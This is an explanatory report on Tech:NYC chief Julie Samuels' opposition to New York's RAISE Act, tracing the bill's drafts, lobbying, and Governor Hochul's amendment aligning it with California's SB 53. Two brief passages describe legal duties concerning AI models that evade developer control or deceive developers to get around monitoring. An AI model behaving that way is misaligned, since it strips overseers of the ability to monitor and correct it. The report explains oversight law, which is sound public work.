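# Julie Samuels, Tech:NYC and the opposition to New York's RAISE Act

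## Who is Julie Samuels, and what did the RAISE Act ask of AI companies?

Julie Samuels is president and chief executive of Tech:NYC, a nonprofit trade group for technology companies in New York. In 2025 the group opposed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), a state bill that would have made developers of the most powerful AI models write safety plans, report dangerous incidents and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would soon weaken it. Samuels welcomed the outcome in Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

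State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, called it "targeted" and stressed that it applied only to the largest companies. According to WRVO's June 2025 public radio report, *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI*, Tech:NYC considered the bill a blanket approach and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as decisions in health care.

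### Samuels and Tech:NYC

Samuels came to technology policy through patent law. She litigated intellectual property and entertainment cases, then joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, as a senior staff attorney. The Business Council of New York State's *Julie Samuels* lists her other title there as Mark Cuban Chair to Eliminate Stupid Patents. She then became executive director and president of Engine, a national advocacy group for technology startups. She had been on Engine's board since its founding in 2011, according to Managing IP's *Julie Samuels joins Engine from EFF*.

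Samuels founded Tech:NYC in 2016. Kokalitcheva (2016), covering the launch for *Fortune*, compared Tech:NYC to sf.citi, a San Francisco group that represented the local industry in talks with regulators. The two groups shared many backers, including Uber, Facebook and Google.

Samuels gave her fullest account of how she sees government and the tech industry before the AI bills, in an August 2021 interview, City & State's *Tech:NYC leader reflects on tech sector's growth over the past 5 years*. Tech:NYC had backed Amazon's plan for a second headquarters in Queens, which failed after progressive Democrats objected. Samuels regretted the loss but called it a "useful wake-up call" for companies that had not bothered to engage with policymakers. She worried that public opinion had swung too far, from seeing technology companies as faultless to seeing them as always wrong. She said there were no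 easy answers on antitrust, privacy and gig work, but that going back to the way things were was impossible. She thought cities that worked with the industry would be better off. Her later worry that the RAISE Act would discourage AI development in New York is consistent with these views.

By the time of that interview, Samuels had announced she was leaving. Jason Myles Clark took over in January 2022, while she stayed on the board and became a partner at Hangar, an investment firm that backs technology for government agencies. Clark stepped down after about a year, and Samuels returned in February 2023 (Eisenpress, *Tech:NYC brings back Julie Samuels as executive director*). She still led the group in August 2026, when Tech:NYC (2026) also listed her as a member of Hochul's FutureWorks Commission, which studies how AI affects workers.

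Outside Tech:NYC, Samuels is on the boards of Engine and of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, according to the Business Council's profile of her. Both groups signed a May 2025 letter against the RAISE Act, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Her board seats alone are not grounds for attributing the letter's arguments to her. Tech:NYC did not sign the letter, although the letter cited its research.

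Tech:NYC is a business league for tax purposes and gets almost all of its income from its members. It began with five members and had more than 800 by August 2021. *Announcing Tech:NYC's New Board* gave the same figure in August 2023, but by January 2026 the number had fallen to 550. Revenue rose for at least part of that period, from $2.0 million in 2023 to $3.9 million in 2024, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Technyc Inc*.

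Fred Wilson, co-founder of the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, chairs Tech:NYC's board, which the group expanded to 60 people in 2023. By December 2025, its leadership page listed executives from Google, Meta and Microsoft alongside investors and the founders of much smaller companies. The group's 2024 tax return reports only five voting directors. That number matches Wilson plus the four-person executive committee: Samuels, Eli Polanco of Nivelo, Kevin Ryan of AlleyCorp and Reshma Saujani of Moms First. None of these five works for a company that trains frontier models, the law's term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

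So Tech:NYC represents both companies that the RAISE Act targeted and hundreds that it would never have affected. Samuels described this difficulty in 2021, when she said that her successor would have to keep the membership both diverse and aligned.

Lobbying is a substantial part of the group's work. It spent about $1.08 million of its roughly $3.5 million total on lobbying and political costs, according to data from its 2024 return compiled by Siviq. The group spent that money before Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act, so the figure doesn't measure what it spent on the bill. In May 2025, with the bill in committee, Tech:NYC took 24 member companies to Albany for 34 meetings with legislators and their staff, according to its *Tech:NYC Heads to Albany for Our Largest Lobby Day Yet*. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that followed AI laws in both California and New York,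 reported that the group lobbied against the RAISE Act.

### The June 2025 text

Gounardes introduced the bill on 27 March 2025. Lawmakers amended it on 3 June and 9 June, and both houses passed it on 12 June, according to Open States' bill history. They passed version S6953-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

The RAISE Act applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million worth of computing. The developer's total covered only the final training run of each model, priced at average US cloud rates, so it excluded salaries, data and abandoned experiments.

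The definition also covered some cheaper models. Developers can use a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities, which is called distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. But a company still had to meet the $100 million test to count as a large developer. A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have made a frontier model but had no obligations under the bill. Neither would a firm that only built a product on another company's model. Universities were exempt for academic research. The bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York.

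The duties all referred to one idea, "critical harm". This meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

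When another person caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented it. The bill would therefore not have covered a hiring tool that discriminated against thousands of applicants.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. It had to describe how the company would reduce the risk of critical harm, protect the model against theft and misuse, and test for danger, including the danger that the model might evade its developer's control. It also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and send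 that version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either office could ask for a fuller copy, from which the company could withhold only what federal law required it to. The company also had to review the protocol every year and keep records of its safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.

Most of this was paperwork, but two provisions went further. One required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm. The other barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. "Deploy" covered both a company's own use of the model and its release to others, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill did not define "unreasonable" and set up no office to license models in advance. The company would have judged the risk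 first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court.

Developers also had to report each safety incident to the same two state bodies within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. An incident did not have to hurt anyone. It could be the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), a model acting without a user's request, a critical failure of safety controls, or unauthorized use, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This early-warning requirement later became one of the main points of negotiation with the governor.

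Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which gave private citizens no right to sue. Penalties depended on severity, with a maximum of $10 million the first time a company broke the law and $30 million each time after that. A court could also order the company to stop the violation.

### What the legislature cut before the vote

The bill Gounardes filed in March 2025 was stricter in most respects than the text that passed. The table compares the New York State Senate's print of the March bill with the passed text.

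| Provision | March 2025 draft | June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year, by an independent third party, with a published report | None |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who warn of serious risk | No such section |
| Duties before training | Newcomers publish a safety protocol before training a model that would make them large developers | None |
| Maximum fines | 5% of total computing cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |
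| Crimes by a model | "Limited" human intervention | "No meaningful" human intervention |
| Harm by another person | Developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Substantial factor, foreseeable and preventable |
| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million in computing |

The change to the fines favored the companies that spent the most on computing. The two formulas give the same maximum at $200 million in computing costs, but a company that had spent $1 billion faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March draft and up to $10 million under the June text. The legislature also removed a clause that let courts look past corporate structures designed to avoid liability. It kept the safety protocol, the duty to have safeguards, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the 72-hour deadline. It tightened the bill in one way, by adding the homeland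 security division to the bodies that received protocols and incident reports.

The audit requirement caused lasting confusion. *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a July summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, listed a yearly independent audit among the bill's requirements, and WRVO's report mentioned a third-party review. The text that passed requires neither. Objections to the cost of compulsory audits, and praise of the bill for requiring them, therefore apply to the March draft.

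### How a chapter amendment works

Hochul signed the RAISE Act subject to a chapter amendment, so the final law differs from the June 2025 text. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), by the government watchdog Reinvent Albany, explains that a governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it instead of vetoing it if the legislature agrees to pass a second bill that changes the first. For example, lawmakers might vote to cut a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor could sign that bill after they agree to raise the limit to $12,000 in the new year, and then sign the second bill once it passes.

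Such an amendment may correct a cross-reference or reverse a bill's purpose. The agreement is informal and not legally binding, though Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which one had failed. The governor's office, legislative leaders and the sponsors usually negotiate it in private. Companies and advocates can press for changes, but the public sees the wording only when the second bill appears, and can't tell from it who asked for which changes.

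There was plenty of time to lobby over the RAISE Act, because the legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until 9 December, almost six months after passing it. Some of Tech:NYC's largest members did their own lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills of this kind. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In January the sponsors introduced the agreed amendment. The New York State Assembly version repealed the entire June article and replaced it with a new one.

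The June 2025 text remained the law until the governor signed the bill amending it. That text had a 90-day delay, so its duties would have begun on 19 March 2026 unless the amendment became law first.

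## Why did Samuels and Tech:NYC oppose the bill, and how did its sponsors answer?

Tech:NYC had worked out most of its objections before Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made large AI developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general and build a shutdown mechanism into their models. Soon afterwards, Tech:NYC's post *What New York Can Learn from California’s AI Safety Bill Failure* explained what the group thought California had got wrong and what New York should do instead. The post is unsigned, so it shows the group's position, but not necessarily Samuels' own.

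Tech:NYC found the wording too vague, citing the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It argued that SB 1047 would have discouraged large developers from making their models public, which would have hurt the startups that build on them. It also called the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", extremely burdensome. It complained that the bill covered only the largest companies, and agreed with Newsom that rules should depend on how people use AI.

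Much of this applied to the RAISE Act, which also covered only the largest developers and banned releases on almost the same grounds. The kill switch objection did not apply, because the June 2025 text had no shutdown requirement.

Bores defended the "unreasonable risk" wording in spring 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*. When the podcaster Nathan Labenz asked how a developer could know whether a risk was unreasonable, Bores answered that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and that exact instructions would soon be out of date. He said he had received about as many requests for more detail as for less.

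Salib (2025), a law professor at the University of Houston, agreed in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that the terms were somewhat ambiguous but thought this a poor reason to reject the bill. He pointed out that all laws contain some vague terms, and that flexible standards have advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. He was answering other critics, not Tech:NYC. The uncertainty was still real for a company facing a $10 million penalty. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society said much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

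Tech:NYC had also asked New York's lawmakers to write AI laws together with the industry. Bores told Tech Brew that he had sent all the major developers a first draft in August 2024 and a second that December, and had received detailed edits each time (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, 2025). He estimated on the podcast that he had accepted about 90% of what the companies sent. He did not say whether Tech:NYC had sent anything.

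### What Samuels said in June 2025

Samuels' known comments on the bill before Hochul signed it are an interview and a short statement, both from the week after the legislature passed it. She is not known to have testified on the RAISE Act in 2025. Tech:NYC testified about AI at an Assembly hearing in September 2024, six months before the bill was introduced.

Samuels told WRVO on 16 June that Tech:NYC did not oppose state regulation as such, but would prefer a national standard. She wanted New York to encourage the development of "smart, responsible AI" and feared that the bill "would push us the other way".

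Two days later Tech:NYC (2025) published a statement, signed by Samuels, about the whole legislative session. She wrote that the legislature had passed several bills, including the RAISE Act, that would squander New York's lead in AI. She called the bills well-intentioned but predicted heavy compliance costs, especially for startups and smaller companies. She said they would prevent finance, advertising and medicine from adopting the latest AI and would put New York at a disadvantage globally. She said Tech:NYC supported regulation that put safety, transparency and accountability first and reflected how companies build and test the technology.

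Samuels did not discuss a particular section of the RAISE Act, estimate its cost or propose an amendment in either place. Her case therefore has to be tested against the bill's text, with some help from Tech:NYC's earlier, fuller argument about SB 1047.

### Startups, finance, advertising and medicine

The RAISE Act's $100 million threshold would have spared an ordinary startup any direct compliance costs. Bores said on The Cognitive Revolution that he chose it because critics of earlier bills had objected that those bills would cover startups. He thought the RAISE Act would cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. Salib made the same point about the threshold and added that the few startups with computing budgets that large could probably afford to write and follow a safety plan.

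Transformer named Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, as a possible exception, because it may be training very large models without yet earning revenue. A startup that kept training frontier models could also have crossed the threshold eventually. But most readers of Samuels' statement would not have taken "startups and smaller companies" to mean companies like these.

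Samuels may have been thinking partly of other bills. She did not name them, but Greenberg Traurig's *New York Poised to Be at the Forefront of AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's list of important AI-related bills awaiting Hochul's decision, has four besides the RAISE Act:

- a requirement that advertisers disclose the use of "synthetic performers", digitally created figures that look like real people;
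- warning labels on social media platforms with features such as infinite scrolling;
- a requirement to get the heirs' consent before using a dead person's voice or likeness in media; and
- wider disclosure rules for automated decision-making by state agencies, local governments and some educational institutions.

The first of these would have affected advertisers of any size, with penalties of up to $5,000, but it would only have required them to disclose a use of AI. None of the four was aimed at banks or doctors. The RAISE Act itself put no duties on a bank or hospital that used another company's model. Samuels' claim that the bills "will prevent" these industries from adopting the latest AI goes well beyond what the RAISE Act's text supports.

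However, startups, banks and hospitals could have suffered indirectly if developers had responded by withholding their best models. Tech:NYC made this argument against SB 1047, and other groups applied it to the RAISE Act. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, warned that the bill could amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York. These models matter to startups because anyone can download and adapt them.

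Labenz, who supported the bill, pressed Bores on this. A company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers and cut off those who misuse it, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. Anyone with the right skills can then remove the safety training. Labenz thought that Meta, then a leading publisher of open models, might finish a powerful new model and keep it private because it couldn't show that releasing it was reasonably safe.

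Bores replied that the bill treated open and closed models alike and left the decision to the company. He did not think it would change companies' behavior, since no board would want to release a product that it expected to kill a hundred people. As far as he could tell, no existing model posed that level of risk. He added that he didn't want to shut down open-source development, and that the legislature could change the law if it began to do so.

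That is a reasonable answer for the models of early 2025, but a weaker one for the more capable models that the bill was written to anticipate. If a developer withheld such a model because it was too dangerous, the law would be working as intended, but startups would still lose access to it. The June 2025 text limited developers' responsibility for other people's misuse, which would have reduced the problem. No one knows how many models companies would have withheld. This indirect harm is still the best argument that the RAISE Act would have hurt small companies, though Samuels did not make it in June.

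It also helps to explain why Tech:NYC criticized SB 1047 in 2024 for covering only the largest companies, while Samuels complained in 2025 about burdens on small ones. The two complaints are compatible if small companies suffer by losing access to large models, but they are hard to reconcile if the burden is compliance, the word Samuels used. Tech:NYC's preferred approach could have put more duties on small companies, because a five-person startup that recommended medical treatments would fall under strict rules for that use.

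### New York's competitive position

Samuels' second argument was that the bills would make New York lose its lead in AI. She noted that a ranking published the week before placed New York City second in the world for startups. In its post on SB 1047, Tech:NYC had counted more than 1,000 AI-related companies and over 40,000 AI professionals in the city. These figures show how much New York had to lose, but Samuels did not estimate how much of it the RAISE Act put at risk.

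In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores answered the general claim that regulation drives companies away, which he attributed to "some actors in the tech industry". He pointed out that Wall Street had not moved to Delaware after New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial institutions in 2017 and extended data security requirements to any business handling New Yorkers' information in 2019. Like the RAISE Act, those rules required companies to set up a security program, document it and report breaches.

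The comparison is useful but imperfect, because banks had been in New York for generations when those rules took effect, whereas most leading AI developers have their headquarters on the West Coast and are choosing where to expand. New York therefore has more reason to worry about its reputation with AI companies than it had with banks.

But a developer that moved every employee to New Jersey would still have had the same duties under the RAISE Act as long as it served New York customers. To avoid them, it would have had to stop offering the model in one of the largest markets in the country. The bill therefore gave developers little direct reason to relocate, although a company might still have avoided New York because it expected more laws to follow.

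### Regulating uses or models

Samuels and Tech:NYC have most consistently favored risk-based regulation, meaning rules that depend on how dangerous a particular use of AI is. In a 2024 post, Tech:NYC argued that a chatbot that answers questions about returning a sweater should not face the same rules as a product that suggests treatments for a serious disease. Samuels made the same case to WRVO in 2025.

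The sweater example is not an argument against the RAISE Act, whatever its merits in general, because the act put no duties on a shop that ran such a chatbot on another company's model.

Bores saw the two kinds of rule as compatible. He told Labenz that he sorted AI bills by whether they dealt with present or future harms and whether they covered a particular use or the model itself. He had bills of several kinds, and said he had written the RAISE Act because most of his colleagues were working on present harms and fewer were working on future ones. He also told Tech Brew that the act was "just one of many bills" on AI.

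Rules for particular uses would also miss some dangers. A regulator can set conditions for software that screens job applicants or recommends treatments, because someone has decided to use it for that purpose. But someone who uses a general-purpose model to make a biological weapon won't apply for permission, and thieves who steal a model's weights can use it for anything. If these dangers are serious, the company that trains the model has to take some of the precautions, and Tech:NYC's proposal included no equivalent precautions.

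Tech:NYC had a stronger argument when it objected to using size as a measure of danger. Computing costs are only a rough guide to what a model can do, as Bores's own example showed. He told Labenz that he had added the clause on distilled models largely in response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained a strong model cheaply. Yet he conceded that the bill might not have covered the DeepSeek model that caused the alarm, because the larger model it had learned from was also below the threshold. A $100 million threshold protects small companies but misses some capable models. Lowering it would have made Samuels' complaint about startups more accurate.

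### The sponsors' case for a safety floor

The sponsors mainly argued that commercial pressure pushes developers to test less for safety. In his op-ed, Bores imagined one company that spends six months on safety testing and a rival that spends three and launches first. The first company loses customers, so it tests its next model for only three months, and then both cut further. He wrote that AI developers were already shortening their safety tests. A legal minimum would reduce the advantage of testing less, because every large developer would have to meet it.

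Leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 to take safety measures, but Bores told Transformer that they had not lived up to the spirit of those promises. He said that companies were not doing the right checks and were releasing models without public safety documents. He thought the state's job was to set "a basic floor of safety" that would hold even when a company was chasing quarterly profits or trying to raise money.

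A few months earlier he had used the same commitments to make a different point, telling Labenz that the bill could not be very onerous because companies had largely agreed to its requirements already and in many cases were meeting them. Both points can be true of different companies. But where companies already comply, a law adds little burden and achieves little. The bill's benefits would have come from changing the behavior of the other companies, which would have put some burden on them.

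The bill also required less by the time it passed. In the podcast interview, Bores described four essential parts: a safety plan, a third-party audit, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The legislature then removed the audit and the whistleblower section. Bores had acknowledged that companies would largely "grade their own homework", and had named the audit and the requirement to be reasonable as two checks on this. Without the audit, the main safeguard against a developer writing an empty plan and following it was the reasonableness requirement, wording that Tech:NYC had called vague in SB 1047.

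In August 2025 the bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, answered opponents in a joint statement, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025). Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments linked to the EU's AI Act. The sponsors said opponents had claimed such safeguards were bad for business or impossible to follow, and that the signatures showed this "was always a lie".

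The signatures are good evidence that large developers could write safety plans and report incidents. They are weaker evidence about the cost of New York's version, which had its own penalties and ban on unreasonably risky releases. Samuels had not claimed that the largest developers were unable to comply, so the signatures aren't evidence against her argument. Her June statement was about startups and the industries that use AI.

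Bores and Gounardes addressed these replies to the industry at large and did not name Samuels or Tech:NYC. The opponents Bores did single out were "venture capital groups in California". He complained to Transformer that these groups had refused to suggest detailed edits and then spent heavily to kill the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the California venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, actively opposed the bill. Transformer found that it had spent more than $100,000 since the start of June on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some of its Facebook ads presented the RAISE Act as bad for startups, much as Samuels had.

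The industry did not all agree, though. Bores told Tech Brew that some venture capital firms and New York startups supported the bill.

### The investors' letter and the coalition letter

Two letters to legislative leaders in May 2025 made a more detailed case against the bill. Samuels has links to both but signed neither.

Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) reproduces a letter of 29 May from New York venture capitalists. Fred Wilson, who chairs Tech:NYC's board, signed it with nine others from Union Square Ventures. Kevin Ryan of AlleyCorp, who is on Tech:NYC's executive committee, also signed. Both men signed under their investment firms' names, and the letter does not mention Tech:NYC.

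The other letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), is dated 12 May. Its signers included Engine and Chamber of Progress, the two groups on whose boards Samuels sits. The table compares the objections in the letters with those Samuels made in June.

| Objection | Samuels | Investors | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on smaller companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
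| Harm to New York's competitive position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules should target specific uses or misuses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory audits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developers' liability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to open-source development | No | Yes | No |
| Reach beyond New York | No | No | Yes |

The investors were most concerned about audits. They argued that there were too few qualified auditors, so mandatory audits would delay new models and give an untested profession power over product development. They expected the audits to favor large corporations over startups. But even in the earlier drafts, only developers that had spent over $100 million on computing would have needed an audit. The same threshold weakens their warning that individuals and small teams would face prohibitive legal risks if they released open-source models.

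The coalition also objected to audits and to fines based on a developer's computing costs. Before the vote, lawmakers changed the fines in the first amended version, published by the New York State Senate, and removed the audit in the second. That may be why Samuels mentioned neither in June, although she never gave that reason.

On liability, the coalition argued that developers of general-purpose models could not foresee every misuse by others, and compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. This criticism was fair to the March draft but much less fair to the June 2025 text, which had narrowed developers' responsibility for other people's misuse. The penalties also applied to failures to carry out the bill's duties, such as having appropriate safeguards, rather than to every harm that followed. Gounardes also used a car comparison, asking whether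 parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags.

The coalition also criticized the bill's exemption for Empire AI, the state's research computing project, asking why any of these models should be exempt if they were inherently dangerous. When Bores discussed academic research with Labenz, he said that universities did not face the same commercial pressure to skip their safety plans. That fits his argument about the race between companies, but a university's model could be stolen or misused like any other.

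## What did Governor Hochul change, and did Tech:NYC get what it wanted?

Hochul replaced the June 2025 text with a version of SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The final law drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum fines by 90%, but it keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Tech:NYC got the law closer to California's that it had asked for, but not the national standard or the rules for particular uses of AI that Samuels had favored in June.

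### From SB 53 to the December deal

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Governor's Office (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, said the law would boost innovation and protect public safety. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) puts the main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

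SB 53 gave the RAISE Act's opponents something to ask for besides a veto, though some still wanted one. Transformer reported in October that Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, another technology trade group, had called on Hochul to reject the bill. NetChoice was still pressing her in mid-November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that by December AI companies and startups were urging her to bring the bill closer to SB 53.

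In the week the bill reached Hochul's desk, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that Hochul had proposed replacing its entire text with SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky's sources were two people who had seen the edits, and City & State New York (2025) also described the proposal as nearly verbatim. The proposal removed the ban on risky releases and the clause on distilled models, and capped every fine at $1 million.

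The talks that followed were short because Hochul had only until 20 December to decide. On 8 December, the bill's sponsors attacked President Trump's plan for an executive order against state AI laws as a giveaway to big technology companies (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025). Trump signed the order on 11 December.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she objected that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". By then, the sponsors had won some changes to her proposal, including faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations. The Senate passed the agreed amendment on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill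 8828*. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text had taken effect on 19 March under its own terms, but the amendment moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

### What the final law requires

The table compares the June 2025 text and SB 53 with the final law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Provision | June 2025 text | SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of frontier models with over $100 million in training compute | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
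| Ban on release | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Office receiving reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
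| Who sues for violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No |

The final law kept the 72-hour deadline, but far fewer events now count as incidents. The theft of a model's weights, for example, could have counted under the June text even if it had hurt no one. Now the developer has to report it only if it has led to injury, death or a catastrophe. Lapowsky wrote that Hochul's proposal required reports only after harm had occurred, which is nearly right. SB 53 and the final law make one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In most other cases, the state lost the early warning that the June text would have given it.

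Without the ban, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It still has to follow its own framework, so the attorney general could seek a fine if it promised to hold back dangerous models and then released one. A developer can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

The final law reaches further than the June text in a few places. It covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, where the June text required at least 100. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The final law also drops the requirement that a model cost over $100 million to train. That could matter more as computing gets cheaper, because the law will still cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever they cost.

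On signing day, the sponsors argued in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that the law offered important protections beyond California's. The texts of the two laws support this claim on several points. New York's deadline is shorter, its fines for repeat violations are higher, and developers must describe their safety practices "in detail". The new office can write regulations. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their major owners and pay the office's costs.

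The sponsors did not mention that SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the New York law doesn't. The legislature had removed the whistleblower section before it passed the bill in June, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and it had removed the independent audit by then too. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly attributes both cuts to the amendment. Hochul isn't to blame for either, though she could have asked for California's whistleblower rules along with the rest of SB 53.

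### Three developers under the two versions

Consider a startup that builds a product on another firm's model, a research lab that has spent over $100 million on training compute but earns little, and a company that has also spent over $100 million on training and has over $500 million in revenue. Suppose the lab and the company have each trained a model that meets both versions' definition of a frontier model.

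| Developer | June 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Startup using another firm's model | No duties | No duties |
| Lab with high computing costs and little revenue | Safety protocol, safeguards, ban on unreasonably risky releases, 72-hour reports; fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | Basic transparency report on release, incident reports, no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; no fine in the main penalty clause |
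| Company with over $500 million in revenue | Same as the lab | Safety framework, fuller transparency report, incident reports, internal-use summaries, registration and fees; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The startup gains nothing from Hochul's changes because it had no obligations under the original bill. It might even have to look more closely at the final law if it modifies the model it uses. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered, since the law counts the computing used for this work toward the 10²⁶ threshold.

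The lab gains the most. Its transparency report need only cover such things as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, and it need not publish one at all if it never makes the model available to outsiders. It must report critical safety incidents, but the law's penalty clause names only large frontier developers. Safe Superintelligence may fit this description. If so, it would have had the full set of duties under the June text but has very few under the final law. Revenue is a poor measure of danger here, because holding off on selling a model does not make it safer. If the lab belonged to a large company, however, the parent's revenue would count toward the $500 million.

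The large company has more paperwork than it would have had under the June text, but it risks far less if it breaks the rules. A first fine could be at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and the company no longer risks a court order stopping a release on the ground that the model is unreasonably dangerous.

Samuels had warned in June about the burden on startups. Hochul's revenue test relieves some startups, but only those that can afford to train a frontier model.

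### The patchwork argument

Samuels made a different argument in December. In her statement on the day of the signing, she said that aligning the act "largely" with California's law was a positive step toward "reducing patchwork policy", the industry's term for differing state laws that one company must follow at once. According to Tech:NYC, she said it would create clearer expectations for companies working across state lines "in the absence of federal action". She thanked Hochul and did not repeat her warnings about startups, finance, advertising or medicine.

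A week earlier, Samuels had urged the governor to align the law with California's. In its newsletter of 12 December, Tech:NYC (2025) quoted her calling the decision a "historic opportunity" to deliver a clear and balanced framework for New York and the country.

Aligning New York's law with California's reduces compliance work for very few companies. A developer that already publishes a framework for California can use much of the same document in New York, whereas the June text would have required a separate protocol with its own definitions. Google and Meta have much more to gain from this than the hundreds of Tech:NYC members that do not train frontier models, which do not benefit directly.

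The remaining differences between the two states' laws create more work for companies but don't conflict. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Cooley thought a single compliance program for both states was feasible, as long as companies allowed for New York's shorter deadline, ownership disclosures and higher fines. It also warned that the new office could create further differences by writing regulations.

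Perfect alignment would also have had a drawback. Lapowsky pointed out that large developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so an exact copy in New York would be largely redundant, apart from letting New York's attorney general punish violations. A second state's law protects the public mainly through requirements that go beyond the first's, which are the ones companies call a patchwork.

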